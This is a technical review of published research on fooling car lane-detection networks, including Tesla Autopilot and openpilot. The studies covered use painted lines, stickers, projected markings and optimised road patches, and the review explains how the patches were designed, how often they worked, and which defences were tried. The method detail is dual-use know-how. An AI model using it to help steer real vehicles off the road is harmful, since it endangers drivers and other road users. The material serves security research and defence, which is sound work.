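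To find out why, the researchers examined the imitation network in one right-hand bend. They traced the 200 strongest activations in one layer back to the pixels that had caused them. On the clean road, these pixels lay mostly along the double yellow line, and the steering output was +0.58, to the right. With the black lines present, the strongest activations came from those lines, and the output changed to −0.18, to the left. This resembled an ordinary left-hand bend, where the strongest activations came from the kerb and the output was −0.24. The researchers suspected that the network had mistaken the lines for a kerb. One bend is not enough to prove this, but Pomerleau's network made a similar mistake when it learned to steer by a ditch.

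A second paper extended the search to pairs of lines at any angle to each other. An exhaustive search would have taken about 45 days for each driving scenario, so Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new pattern on the basis of earlier results. They compared several search goals. One was to maximise the sum of the steering angles in a chosen direction, and another was to maximise

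Σ |θ_attack − θ_normal|

where θ_attack and θ_normal are the steering angles in each frame with and without the marks. The table gives the share of 600 runs in which the car entered the opposite lane or collided.

| Manoeuvre | Opposite lane, searching by steering sum | Opposite lane, searching by steering difference | Collision, searching by steering difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left bend | 81.8% | 99.8% | 0% |
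| Straight road | 1% | 77.3% | 7.5% |
| Right bend | 24.5% | 100% | 95.2% |

On the straight road, the steering sum was a poor measure because the car swerved and then steered back, so the two movements cancelled out. The absolute difference counts both movements. The network could steer back because its training had included cars that started out of position, much as Pomerleau had trained ALVINN on shifted images.

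The search keeps returning to patterns similar to those that have already succeeded, so a high percentage mainly shows that successful patterns were easy to find. It does not give the chance that a particular mark will work. The first paper concluded that driving straight is fairly safe, but the 77.3 per cent result shows that this held only for simpler marks and a cruder search.

The researchers also tried to make the car take a different road at a junction without causing a collision or lane violation. For five of the six possible changes of route, between 1.4 and 25.9 per cent of the patterns they tried worked. No pattern made a car turn left when it should have gone straight on.

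### Inside Tesla's lane detection

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) studied the same question on a production car, a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The lab had broken into the car's Autopilot computer, so it could study the software and observe it running.

A single large neural network handled most of the camera tasks. One of its outputs was a lane map of 640 by 416 values, showing where in the image it had found lane lines. Other software traced lines through this map, placed control points along them to form curves and filtered out suspected false detections. The remaining lines, the road edges and a history of earlier lanes went into a continually updated map of the surroundings. The controller located the car in that map and chose the steering. One function that converted image positions into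 distances had "flat_world" in its name, which suggests that Tesla also relied on the flat-road assumption.

The lab could replace the camera image in the computer's memory and read the resulting lane map. It treated everything in between as a black box because it could not easily take apart the compiled network. The lab used this access to its own car to design the road marks, but an attacker would not need to break into the victim's car to use them.

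In the first lane experiment, the researchers tried to hide a real line. Strong digital noise over the left line removed it from the lane map, but weaker noise had almost no effect. They then put patches around a real line on the ground, and the car's display showed only the right line. They expected a driver to notice even the smallest patches that worked. They concluded that the detector was robust against this attack, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly hidden lines.

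In the second experiment, the researchers tried to create a false lane line, which was much easier. When they added three small squares to a camera image, the network detected a lane line with high confidence. They then put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the painted lines stopped, and let the car cross with Autosteer on. The software treated the stickers as a continuation of a lane line. Halfway across, the software treated the line that should have been on the car's left as the one on its right, and the car drove into the oncoming lane.

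The report gives neither the speed nor the number of attempts, so the test shows that the error could happen but not how often. The lane detector supplied a false line, the filter for false detections did not remove it, and the controller followed it. The researchers found that steering decisions in this test depended only on the camera's lane lines. They argued that a car on an ordinary road should recognise and ignore a line that leads to the wrong side.

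Tencent Keen Security Lab published its findings with Tesla's reply. Tesla said the lane test was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be prepared to do so. The lab had also steered the car with a gamepad after breaking into its computer, and Tesla said it had already fixed the main weakness behind that attack. Tesla mentioned no fix for the lane-line attack in its reply. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla ruled the report ineligible for its bug bounty, a reward for finding security flaws, but praised the skill behind it. Elon Musk called it "solid work", according to the South China Morning Post.

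### Lane lines made of light

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues used projectors and digital billboards instead of paint or stickers. ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems, and a phantom is an image that such a system treats as a real object. The targets were a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance unit that issues warnings. The attack required no knowledge of either system's software. Most of the tests used images of pedestrians and road signs, but one used lane markings.

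In that test, an assistant held a projector that cast false markings onto the road, and the Model X swerved to follow them. The driver then braked and took control, according to Ben-Gurion University's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a copy of an Ars Technica article. The article describes one swerve and doesn't give the car's speed or the number of attempts. JNS's *Israeli cyber experts manage to fool autonomous vehicle systems with phantom images* adds that the markings led into the opposite lane. It says a drone projected them, but the Ars Technica article says a person held the projector because of local drone laws.

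Nassi and colleagues attribute phantoms to how companies train object detectors. The training images contain real objects but no projections labelled as fake, so a network learns to match shapes and colours but not to check whether an object is solid. A radar could in principle reveal that a projected pedestrian is fake, but the researchers believe that Tesla's software brakes as a precaution even when only the camera detects an obstacle. A radar cannot expose a false lane line, because real paint is flat too. The countermeasure they propose examines an object's light, context, surface and depth, but the depth check would be of little use for lane lines.

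A false lane line also has to last longer than a false sign. In one of their tests, a stop sign that appeared on a billboard for 125 milliseconds made the Tesla stop. With the openpilot steering limit from the previous section, a false path that lasted as long would have moved a car traveling at 45 mph only about 1.4 mm sideways by the time the path disappeared.

### A strip one centimetre wide

Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, returned to the Model S to find out how faint a mark could be and still produce a lane line. Several of them worked at the Tencent lab, and they used the same model with the same hardware and software versions. They probably kept the software, by then three years old, because their access depended on a security hole that Tesla had closed in version 2018.24, according to Tencent's 2019 report.

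They called their attack black-box because they did not know how the network worked. But they had to analyse the car's software in detail to find where the camera image entered the graphics processor's memory and where the lane map came out. Without that access, they would have had to lay each trial mark on a road and drive up to it, which they considered too laborious.

They rated each mark by

S = V_lane / V_mark

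Here V_lane is the total brightness of the false line in the lane map, where brighter pixels mean greater confidence. V_mark is the total brightness the mark adds to the camera image. A high score means a faint mark produced a strong line. If no line appears, the score is zero.

The researchers tested five camera images, including one from an underground garage and one of a dirty corner. Their alterations produced a lane line on the side under test in all five images, where there had been none before. The best marks raised the brightness of the affected pixels by 7 to 28 steps on a scale of 255, or about 3 to 11 per cent. Scores ranged from 108 on dirty ground to 579 on clean, bright ground, where a faint mark stands out more.

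In three of the images, the best mark was only 1 cm wide, about a tenth of the width of an ordinary lane line. For the 1,000-pixel camera in earlier examples, a strip that wide covers one pixel at 10 m. Tesla's lane map has half the resolution of its camera image, so the strip would be half a pixel wide there. The network could still detect the strip because it was long enough to cover many pixels in a row, each only slightly brighter than the road.

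White stickers on a real road also produced a false line, in both bright and dark conditions. The researchers recorded 60 frames of the lane map as the car approached, so the result depends less on any one frame than a test with a single altered image would.

Finally, they let the car cross an intersection with Autosteer on, at an average speed of just over 40 km/h. It followed the false line and ended up 5.1 m off course, in the oncoming lane, without anyone touching the controls. As in the 2019 test, the marks misled the detector and the later stages did not correct the error. Jing and colleagues describe only this one drive and give no success rate. Tesla confirmed to them that the marks could change the car's behaviour, repeated that drivers must pay full attention and mentioned no plan for a fix.

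### Why a sensitive detector invents lines

Tencent's two experiments had opposite results, probably for the same reason. A detector reports a line when the evidence for it passes a threshold. Lowering that threshold helps it find worn lines but also makes it report more false ones.

Suppose a detector gives every candidate line a score that varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Bare road scores 0 on average, a faint false mark 1.5 and a badly worn real line 2. The table shows how often the detector would report a line at two thresholds.

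| Candidate | Reported if the score exceeds 3 | Reported if the score exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Badly worn real line | 16% | 84% |
| Faint false mark | 7% | 69% |
| Bare road | 0.1% | 16% |

The lower threshold finds five times as many worn lines but accepts ten times as many false marks. Filtering and tracking can remove most of the random detections on bare road, since these rarely recur in the same place, but are less effective against a sticker, which stays in place.

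Training a network to tell worn lines from false marks can ease the trade-off, but the usual training data has the opposite effect. Labels like CULane's continue across gaps in the paint, so a network trained on them learns to treat a few fragments in the right arrangement as a whole line. This is useful on a motorway with worn paint, but it may also be why three small squares were enough to create a line in Tencent's test.

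The problem is worse at intersections, where there is often no real line to conflict with the false one. Tesla's rules for combining lines are not public, but under openpilot's formula from the previous section, a line with a confidence of 0.9 and no line on the other side would determine 90 per cent of the desired path.

Jing and colleagues suggested several defences. The software could reject lines that are much thinner than normal or that turn too sharply, but rejecting thin lines would also discard some worn ones. Checking where a line leads against oncoming traffic or satellite positioning avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the line looks. Developers could also add false marks to the training images. *LanEvil* (2024), a benchmark of road scenes that mislead lane detectors, reports that training on hard examples improved robustness to lighting effects by 3.76 per cent,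 so this may help only modestly.

### Would a driver be fooled, or take over?

If someone repainted a road so that its lane led into oncoming traffic, some human drivers would probably follow it too, so an accident there would reveal little about the software. The same is true to some extent of the projected markings, which Jing and colleagues say a driver can easily notice and which work only in the dark. It is much less true of a few small stickers or a strip 1 cm wide, because a driver who saw them would have no reason to treat them as the edge of a lane. Boloor and colleagues' black lines were plainly visible, but they were not the colour of a lane marking.

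None of these studies tested whether human drivers would notice the marks, though. The researchers called the marks unobtrusive based on their own judgement and, in Jing and colleagues' case, a count of altered pixels. Jing and colleagues also concede that an attentive driver who knew about the attack might spot the marks. Other drivers might see the marks but ignore them, and so have no warning until the car changed direction.

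Tesla answered that the driver would then take over. This fits the definition of a Level 2 system, and the driver in the projector test did take over. But the article about that test cites a 2019 survey in which nearly half of the drivers thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on.

Jing and colleagues replied that even an alert driver would be too slow. They calculated that their car needed only 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 m sideways, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds that drivers take to react to something unexpected. A real swerve would take longer than 0.918 seconds. The figure matches a car that instantly starts driving at 30 degrees to its lane at 40 km/h. A car that started straight and accelerated sideways at a constant rate would need 12 m/s² to move as far in that time, more than ordinary tyres can provide.

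Their conclusion still partly holds after the correction. At a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², the most that UN Regulation 79 allows, a car takes about 1.8 seconds to move 5.1 m sideways. A driver who reacts after 1.35 seconds would prevent part of that movement, but the car would already be 2.7 m off course, far enough to meet oncoming traffic.

Another objection to the Tesla sticker tests is where they took place. Sato and colleagues point out that Tencent's false line worked on a stretch without real lane lines, outside the conditions for which lane centering is designed. Experts quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* likewise placed the test outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. Jing and colleagues' drive also took place at an intersection. This limits what the tests show about motorways, but they are still relevant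 because Autosteer stayed on while the car crossed and drivers use such systems on roads with intersections. On roads with real lane lines, Sato and colleagues found drawn lines much less effective than patches optimised for the purpose.

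## 2020–2021: road patches optimised against the whole control loop

Tencent's stickers created a false line where the road had no real one. Sato and colleagues tried the harder task of moving a car out of a lane with intact markings, the setting for which carmakers design lane centering. Their patch was a grey rectangle on the road that looked like a dirty repair. Roadside objects such as billboards would not have worked, because the software crops them out of the image before passing it to the network. The pattern on the patch could be lighter than its asphalt-coloured base but had to stay darker than lane paint. Wherever the patch covered a lane line, the same line had to appear on top so that a human driver would still see the correct lane.

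An early version of the work, *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), covered only three stretches of highway, one of them simulated. The car left its lane after 0.9 to 1.3 seconds. The full study appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021.

### What counted as success

An attack succeeded if it moved the car 0.735 m sideways on a highway, or 0.285 m on a local road, in less than 2.5 seconds. The distances come from

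(lane width − car width) / 2

for a Toyota RAV4 that is 2.13 m wide with its mirrors, in lanes 3.6 m and 2.7 m wide. A car that starts in the middle of its lane then just touches the line. Success therefore means the start of a lane departure, which may or may not end in a collision.

The time limit comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to see and recognise a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. These figures are for braking, but Sato and colleagues argue that they also suit a driver who is only supervising the steering. They chose the shortest of several official values. Jing and colleagues used 1.20 to 1.35 seconds for the same purpose, so a quick driver might stop a two-second attack that meets Sato and colleagues' criterion. But in a simulator study that Sato and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of participants failed to prevent a crash that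 came 6.2 seconds after Autopilot stopped working.

### Predicting what the camera will see next

Because the rate limit makes a single false frame harmless, the patch has to keep misleading the network while the car turns and the camera's view of the patch changes. After ten faulty frames at 45 mph, the example car is only 9 cm off its line but points about 1.6 degrees to one side. A spot on the patch 20 m ahead then appears about 0.6 m further to the other side than it would without the attack.

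Finding an effective pattern usually takes thousands of trials, too many for a real car and very slow in a full simulator. Sato and colleagues instead used the closed-loop method described in the first section, which needs only one recording of the road without a patch. In simplified notation, each step is

τₜ = ALC(Xₜ, Sₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = M(Sₜ, τₜ) + εₜ

Xₜ is the image that the network receives in frame t, and Sₜ is the car's position, heading and speed. ALC is the complete lane centering system, which turns Xₜ and Sₜ into a steering command τₜ. The bicycle model M then gives the car's next state, and the software builds the next image to match that state, with the patch in its new position. The small random error εₜ keeps the patch's pattern from depending on one exact path.

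### Bending the path instead of turning the wheel

The attacker also has to know which pixels to change. The standard method is to write the goal as a formula and calculate how much each pixel affects it. This calculation fails for the steering angle, the obvious goal, because the MPC controller computes that angle through a numerical search, which leaves no simple formula to differentiate.

Sato and colleagues therefore chose a goal one step earlier in the chain, the slope of the desired path. They added it up over all points of the path and all frames:

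B = Σₜ Σ_d ρₜ′(d)

Here ρₜ(d) is the sideways position of the path d metres ahead in frame t, positive to the left, and ρₜ′(d) is its slope there. Raising B bends the path left, and lowering it bends the path right. The controller follows the path, so it steers the car in the same direction. A separate penalty limits how much the pattern brightens the patch.

For example, a path that bends left with a curvature of 0.001 per metre has a slope of 0.001d, which adds up to 1.275 over the points from 0 to 50 m. A path shifted half a metre to the left but parallel to the lane has zero slope everywhere, so its sum is zero. This makes B a good substitute for the steering angle, because a parallel false path does little harm.

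The step from lane points to a curve also has to be differentiable. Least squares meets this requirement because its solution is a formula:

c = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀy

The vector y contains the sideways positions of the points, V contains powers of their distances, and c contains the coefficients of the curve. The coefficients change in proportion to the positions. In the earlier five-point example, each centimetre of error in the farthest point adds about 0.00003 per metre to the curvature. The attack software averages the left and right curves to get the path. This is simpler than openpilot's own planner, but the trial drives used openpilot's real steering decisions.

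The software alternates between the two calculations. It simulates a drive over the current patch, works out how the pixels in each frame should change, combines these changes into one new patch and simulates the drive again. When combining the changes, it gives more weight to frames in which the patch fills more of the image. The combined change only approximates the true derivative, partly because each round treats the frames as fixed, although a new patch would change the drive and therefore the frames. The process ends when the simulated car has moved far enough sideways.

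### Eighty scenarios from recorded drives

The recordings came from comma2k19, a public collection of more than 33 hours of driving between San Jose and San Francisco. Sato and colleagues chose 40 ten-second clips with no vehicle close ahead, half from highways and half from local roads. They designed one patch for each clip to push the car left and another to push it right, which gave 80 scenarios. The patches were 5.4 m wide, wider than the lane, and 24 to 36 m long. The attack was white-box and targeted openpilot 0.7.0.

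| Penalty on brightness | Average change in pixel value | Success rate | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1.8% | 97.5% | 0.903 s |
| Medium | 3.3% | 100% | 0.887 s |
| Weak | 7.1% | 100% | 0.886 s |

These times are close to the minimum that the rate limit allows for the example car, which is 0.73 seconds in a local lane at 45 mph and 0.77 seconds in a highway lane at 30 m/s. The false path must therefore have been strong almost from the start and stayed strong as the car turned.

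The patches also usually worked when the actual drive differed from the predicted one. They succeeded in 95 per cent of scenarios when random errors put the car an average of 1 m from its predicted position, and in at least 88 per cent when the car started almost at the edge of its lane. But all these drives began about 7 m before the patch, so they left out the approach, when a real system would already have the patch in view.

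The researchers compared the attack with two simpler ones. The first had the same path-bending goal but designed the patch for a single frame, using random shifts and rotations instead of the predicted drive. The second was a solid white line, 10 cm wide, drawn straight across the area of the patch. For each scenario, the researchers tried every combination of start and end points at 20 cm intervals and kept the best line.

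| Length of the altered area | Patch with predicted drive | Single-frame patch | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.25% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% |
| 24 m | 90.75% | 21.25% | 31.25% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 53.75% |

Both attacks used the same goal, so the gap between the first two columns of results shows how much the motion model contributed. The drawn line did better than the single-frame patch at every length, and at 36 m it worked in more than half of the scenarios. Real lane lines therefore protect well against a short false line but much less against a long one. Sato and colleagues point out that drivers can easily guess how a painted line will affect the car and take over at once.

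### Other versions of openpilot

Sato and colleagues repeated the test on two older openpilot networks. Patches designed for version 0.5.9 succeeded in every scenario, and those for 0.6.6 in 90 per cent. The more advanced memory in version 0.7.0 gave no visible extra protection over the simple one in 0.5.9. The researchers suspected that 0.6.6 was more resistant because of batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network, but other research had found that this step makes networks easier to attack.

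When Sato and colleagues used a patch designed for one version against the other two, it worked in 63 per cent of cases on average. An attacker might not need the exact version that a car runs. The result is only weak evidence about other makes, because one company had built all three networks. Sato and colleagues say it is unclear whether Tesla's or GM's systems are vulnerable. They expect systems with similar neural networks to share the weakness, but they did not test any.

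### A miniature road

In all these tests, software added the patch to the image. To test whether the patch would work through a real camera, Sato and colleagues built a 1:12-scale paper road and pointed openpilot's camera device at it. Without the patch, the system computed a steering wheel angle of 0.9 degrees to the right. With the patch, it computed 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees predicted from the digital design for the same position.

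The result stayed at about 23 to 26 degrees across 45 camera positions, and between 20.2 and 24.5 degrees across 12 lighting conditions from 15 to 1,210 lux. The lighting ranged from a dim sunrise or sunset to an overcast midday, so the test did not include night or bright, direct sunlight (about 111,000 lux).

The steering measurements also came from a stationary camera. At openpilot's rate limit, the steering wheel would need about a second to turn 24.5 degrees, and in that time a car on a highway would travel almost 30 m. The miniature test shows that a physical pattern can produce the intended error in the lane detector, but not that the error would last while a full-sized car bounced and turned on a real road.

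### Crashes in a simulator

The closed-loop tests in the LGSVL driving simulator used openpilot 0.6.6, the version that had resisted the attack best. The patch was meant to steer the car into a concrete barrier on the left on a highway at 65 mph, and into an oncoming truck on a local road at 45 mph. The car started 50 or 100 m before the patch, in nine positions across the lane. In every run, it first steered towards the middle of the lane, then turned left at the patch and hit the barrier or the truck. Without the attack, it strayed less than 2 cm on average.

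The attack succeeded in 0.97 seconds on the highway and 1.36 seconds on the local road. By Jing and colleagues' figures, a driver on the local road would only just have begun to react. If the sideways acceleration on the highway grew steadily, it reached about 4.7 m/s², well above the 3 m/s² that UN Regulation 79 permits in Europe. That limit would hardly have helped, though, because a car can drift 0.735 m in about a second without exceeding it.

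The simulator patch was 70 m long, about twice as long as the longest ones in the recorded drives, and the simulation had no driver or emergency braking. In *WIP*, a short workshop paper from a group that overlaps with Sato's, Liang, Jiao and colleagues ran similar simulations and varied the share of pixels the pattern could change. The car left its lane when that share was 50 or 30 per cent but stayed in it at 10 per cent. In successful attacks, the car went more than a metre off course, then steered back into its lane once it had passed the patch.

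### The real car drove without a patch

For the road trials, Sato and colleagues installed openpilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove it along a little-used dead-end road at about 28 mph (45 km/h). Instead of placing a patch on the road, they changed openpilot's code to replace the lane detector's output with a sequence of false results recorded in the simulator at the same speed. The trials therefore tested everything after lane detection (the planner, the controller, the car's steering and its factory safety systems), but not the camera or the neural network.

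Cardboard boxes next to the lane represented barriers and oncoming traffic. The car hit them in all ten trials with false results, five times with its front and five times with its side. It never touched a box in the ten trials without false results. Toyota's own steering limits evidently allowed commands large enough to take the car out of its lane at this speed.

None of the other assistance functions prevented a collision:

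- Lane departure warning stayed silent because openpilot bases it on the same lane detection as the steering.
- Adaptive cruise control did nothing because it detected no vehicle ahead.
- Forward collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, too late for a driver to respond.
- Automatic emergency braking never acted. According to the manual, it brakes only when a collision is extremely likely.

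The result for emergency braking may not apply to other obstacles. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) concede in *WIP*, a workshop paper on the trials and the user study, that the boxes were smaller than the targets in standard tests. Cardboard also reflects radar much more weakly than a truck's metal. The failure of lane departure warning applies more widely, because any warning that relies on the attacked lane lines will also fail.

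Because the false results came from a recording, they also did not respond to the car's actual position. With a real patch, the network might have found the true lane again as the view changed, or the error might have grown. Sato and colleagues say on their project page that they did not confirm the complete attack on a real vehicle. They had no access to a private test track, and openpilot would not engage in the Camry below 28 mph. A miniature patch misled the real camera and network, and in a separate test false lane lines made a real car leave its lane, but only simulations combined the two steps.

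### Would drivers take over?

Sato and colleagues showed 100 people recruited online still images from the driver's seat on a local road. The images represented moments from 3 seconds to 1 second before the car would leave its lane. Participants imagined that lane centering was on and decided whether to take over. They did not know the study was about security.

Even with the most visible pattern, fewer than 25 per cent of participants wanted to take over in the last image, just before the patch began to affect the steering. At 2.5 seconds, when an average driver could still prevent the lane departure, the figure was below 20 per cent. For the two fainter patterns, it was below 15 per cent, about the same as for a plain grey patch.

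The study excluded everyone who wanted to take over on the unaltered road, which biased the sample towards people who trust the system. In their workshop paper, Sato and colleagues acknowledge this bias and add that people recruited online may not be typical drivers. They also acknowledge that a strange-looking patch could make drivers more alert, but they consider this a minor effect because the car leaves its lane about one second after the patch starts to work. If moving the hands takes 0.75 seconds, the driver has only 0.25 seconds to recognise the problem.

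That argument assumes a driver who does not react until the car swerves and whose hands are off the wheel or resting passively on it. Still images cannot show how much a firm grip would help. The study does support the narrower claim that most people have no reason to see a stained repair as a danger to lane centering. Sato and colleagues also checked the manuals of 11 carmakers and found none that listed dirty roads or patches among the conditions the system cannot handle. They proposed adding such a warning as a first step.

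### Filtering the camera image

The cheapest technical defence would be to clean each image before it reaches the network, because this requires no retraining. Sato and colleagues tried five such filters:

- JPEG compression, which discards fine detail.
- Bit-depth reduction, which leaves fewer levels of brightness.
- Random noise, which can drown out a faint pattern.
- Median blurring, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its surroundings.
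- An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it to resemble normal road scenes.

Sato and colleagues ran each of the five filters at several strengths and measured how often the attack succeeded and how often the car stayed in its lane when there was no attack. All five could reduce the attack's success, but only at strengths that also disturbed normal driving. At settings that did not, the attack still succeeded in 99 to 100 per cent of scenarios. Bit-depth reduction stopped 46 per cent of the attacks at one setting, but the car then left its lane in 10 per cent of the normal drives.

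The probable reason is that researchers developed these filters against faint digital noise that people cannot see. The patch consists of light and dark areas that are plainly visible on the road, much like worn lane paint, and a filter strong enough to remove them also removes useful markings. The study reports no patches redesigned to get past a particular filter, so an attacker who knew of the filter might do even better. It also leaves open whether adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, would help.

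### Checking the camera against a map or a laser scanner

A car could detect that the camera's lane lines are wrong by checking them against a second source. Lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, can detect lane paint by how strongly it reflects the laser light. Sato and colleagues thought lidar was too expensive for ordinary cars, at $4,000 or more per unit at the time. They thought it was more realistic to use a high-definition map, which stores the exact position of lane lines. But such a map is expensive to create and keep up to date, and Tesla had rejected the approach as "non-scalable".

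Even with a map, normal errors can look like an attack. The car may misjudge its own position or heading, and the lane detector makes mistakes on ordinary roads. A check that caught every curvature error above the critical 0.00026 per metre would also flag the 0.0004 error that can occur when the car's nose dips in a bend. It would have to wait to see whether the error lasted, leaving the driver less time to respond.

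A looser check, with a tolerance of 0.001 per metre, would still be useful. The brief dip would cause no alarm, and an attacker who stayed below the tolerance would need about 1.3 seconds to move the car out of its lane at 30 m/s. The 24.5-degree steering wheel angle from the miniature test would hold the example car on a circle with a radius of about 95 m. That curvature is more than 0.01 per metre, over ten times the tolerance and sharper than any normal motorway bend. A map could therefore stop the strongest attacks without being precise to the centimetre, but an attacker could respond with a gentler false bend.

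The map check also depends on knowing where the car is. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) reverses the comparison, using lane detection to check cars whose satellite positioning is under attack. It excludes attacks on both sources at once, on the grounds that nobody had shown one and that it would be hard to achieve. If only one source is false, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which source to trust. For a Level 2 system, an early warning to the driver may be enough.

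Sato and colleagues tested neither kind of cross-check. They told 13 companies about their findings, and UC Irvine's *Computer Science Team Presents Research* (2021) reports that ten had replied and started investigations, but not whether any changed its system.

### Steering by uncertainty

Another defence tries to limit the patch's effect on the steering once the network has been misled. Liang and colleagues noticed that openpilot's confidence in both lane lines fell sharply as the car approached a patch, before it began to deviate. The planner then relied more on the predicted path, but the patch had bent that path in the same direction, so following it also took the car out of its lane.

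Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, used the fall in confidence as a trigger. Below a set threshold, their software stops relying on openpilot's normal output and estimates how uncertain each point of the lane lines is:

σ²_total = σ²_data + σ²_model

The network estimates the first part, which covers noise in the image, because it is trained to predict the size of its own errors. For the second part, which covers situations unlike the training data, the software uses Monte Carlo dropout. It runs the network 20 times, each time with a random fifth of the units in certain layers switched off, and measures how much the outputs differ.

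The software then moves each lane line inwards by σ_total. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the two lines approach each other and enclose a roughly triangular area in front of the car. In fitting the new lines, the software gives more weight to points with little uncertainty, which are mostly the near ones. It averages the two lines, again favouring the more certain one, to get a cautious path. The final path is

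y = (1 − p) y_cautious + p y_openpilot

where p is the overall confidence. At a confidence of 0.3, the cautious path has a weight of 70 per cent.

Three further changes support this one. The software keeps the results of the last seven frames, or 0.35 seconds, and uses the one with the highest confidence. The MPC's penalty rises steeply as the car nears the edge of the triangular area. The car also brakes hard while confidence is low, so a given curvature error moves it sideways less each second.

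On recorded highway images at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the attack moved unmodified openpilot more than 1.5 m sideways, and the defence reduced this by 66.8 per cent. Braking could not contribute to the reduction because the recording fixed the car's speed. Jiao and colleagues also tested the defence in the LGSVL simulator, where braking could contribute, and varied the patch's position and the share of pixels it could alter. The defence reduced the largest deviation from 0.8–1.2 m to 0.1–0.4 m, a reduction of 55 to 91 per cent. This keeps the car inside a highway lane, but in a 2.7 m local lane, where the limit is 0.285 m, the largest remaining deviation would still count as a successful attack.

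The defence could cause rear-end collisions if it brakes hard at each false alarm. Confidence stayed fairly stable in the ordinary drives that Jiao and colleagues examined, but they give no false-alarm rate for roads with worn paint, glare or snow, where low confidence is normal.

Jiao and colleagues also report no test against an attacker who knows of the defence. They made their patches with the original method, which aimed to bend the path and did not try to keep confidence high. The same network outputs the confidence score, so a white-box attacker could include it in the goal and look for a patch that bends the path without setting off the trigger. That extra condition might make the patch weaker or easier to see, but the size of the effect would need to be tested.

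## 2021–2026: whether attacks on lane detectors make cars leave the lane

Sato and colleagues traced the error caused by their road patch through to the steering. Many studies of attacks on automated driving measure only how often a neural network is wrong. Whether an error in lane detection makes the car steer wrongly depends on the shape of the error, how long it lasts and how the rest of the system responds.

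Suppose a detector using the 1,000-pixel camera from earlier examples views a straight road and places both lane lines 0.4 m too far to the left but parallel to the real ones. The error exceeds 20 pixels at distances under 20 m, so TuSimple's scoring counts those points as wrong. But a car that followed these lines would settle 0.4 m left of the middle and stay inside a US highway lane.

Suppose the detector places both lines correctly beside the car but gives them a false curvature of 0.001 per metre. The error reaches 20 pixels only 40 m ahead, so the scoring counts all nearer points as correct. At 30 m/s, a car that followed the false bend would leave its lane in about 1.3 seconds.

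How long an error stays on one side also matters. Because of the rate limit, a detector whose errors switch sides from frame to frame could score very badly and still barely move the car.

### Four detectors, one steering controller

In 2021, Sato and Chen connected four published detectors to openpilot's steering controller. SCNN labels pixels, Ultra Fast picks a cell in each row, LaneATT adjusts straight anchor lines to fit the lane, and PolyLaneNet outputs curves. They attacked each of 20 recorded highway drives twice, once to steer the car left and once to steer it right. As in the road patch study, software rebuilt the camera image after every steering command. An attack again succeeded if it moved the car 0.735 m within 2.5 seconds, but this time the distance was measured toward the intended side and relative to the same simulated drive without an attack.

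Sato and Chen tried three attacks, all meant to shift the average position of the detected lines to one side of the image. The first was the white-box road patch. The second was a black-box version, which estimated the effect of each pixel from repeated queries to the detector. The third was a drawn line, whose start, end and width the software optimised by trial and error.

| Detector | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with drawn line | Success of drawn line | Success of white-box patch | Success of black-box patch |
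|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 78% | 90% | 78% | 53% |
| SCNN | 89% | 72% | 58% | 78% | 43% |
| Ultra Fast | 87% | 58% | 83% | 75% | 50% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 68% | 30% | 48% | 25% |

The accuracy figures come from TuSimple images and the success rates from the simulated drives. LaneATT had the best accuracy without an attack and with a drawn line, yet drawn lines pushed its car out of the lane most often. PolyLaneNet had the worst accuracy without an attack, but its car was the hardest to push out.

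Sato and Chen suggest that a drawn straight line may suit LaneATT's straight anchors particularly well. LaneATT may also have adapted too closely to TuSimple's images, which are brighter and have more contrast than those from the simulated drives. PolyLaneNet's tendency to predict straight lines probably helped it because highways are mostly straight, but it could be a handicap on a winding road.

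PolyLaneNet's advantage may also be smaller than the table suggests. Lines designed against PolyLaneNet made its car leave the lane, to either side, in 48 per cent of cases, while lines designed against LaneATT made the PolyLaneNet car leave the lane in 90 per cent. PolyLaneNet was therefore easy to mislead with the right line, but the search was worse at finding such a line when run on PolyLaneNet directly.

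The attacker also had limited control over the direction. With the white-box patch, 15 to 30 per cent of the cars left the lane on the side the attacker did not intend. This matters much more to an attacker who wants to steer a car into oncoming traffic than to one who only wants a crash.

Even without an attack, these simulated cars strayed more than 0.735 m from the human driver's path in 5 to 30 per cent of the drives, with PolyLaneNet again doing best. Sato and Chen attribute this partly to an inaccurate motion model and to human drivers who did not keep to the middle of the lane. The four detectors also do not use information from earlier frames, unlike openpilot's own network. The success rates are therefore more useful for comparing detectors than for predicting how a production car would behave.

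### Scoring the drive instead of the lines

The mismatch led to two new measures, which Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, based on the car's position. The first, end-to-end lateral deviation (E2E-LD), is the car's greatest distance from the lane centre during a closed-loop drive:

E2E-LD = max |Lₜ − Cₜ|, for t ≤ T_E

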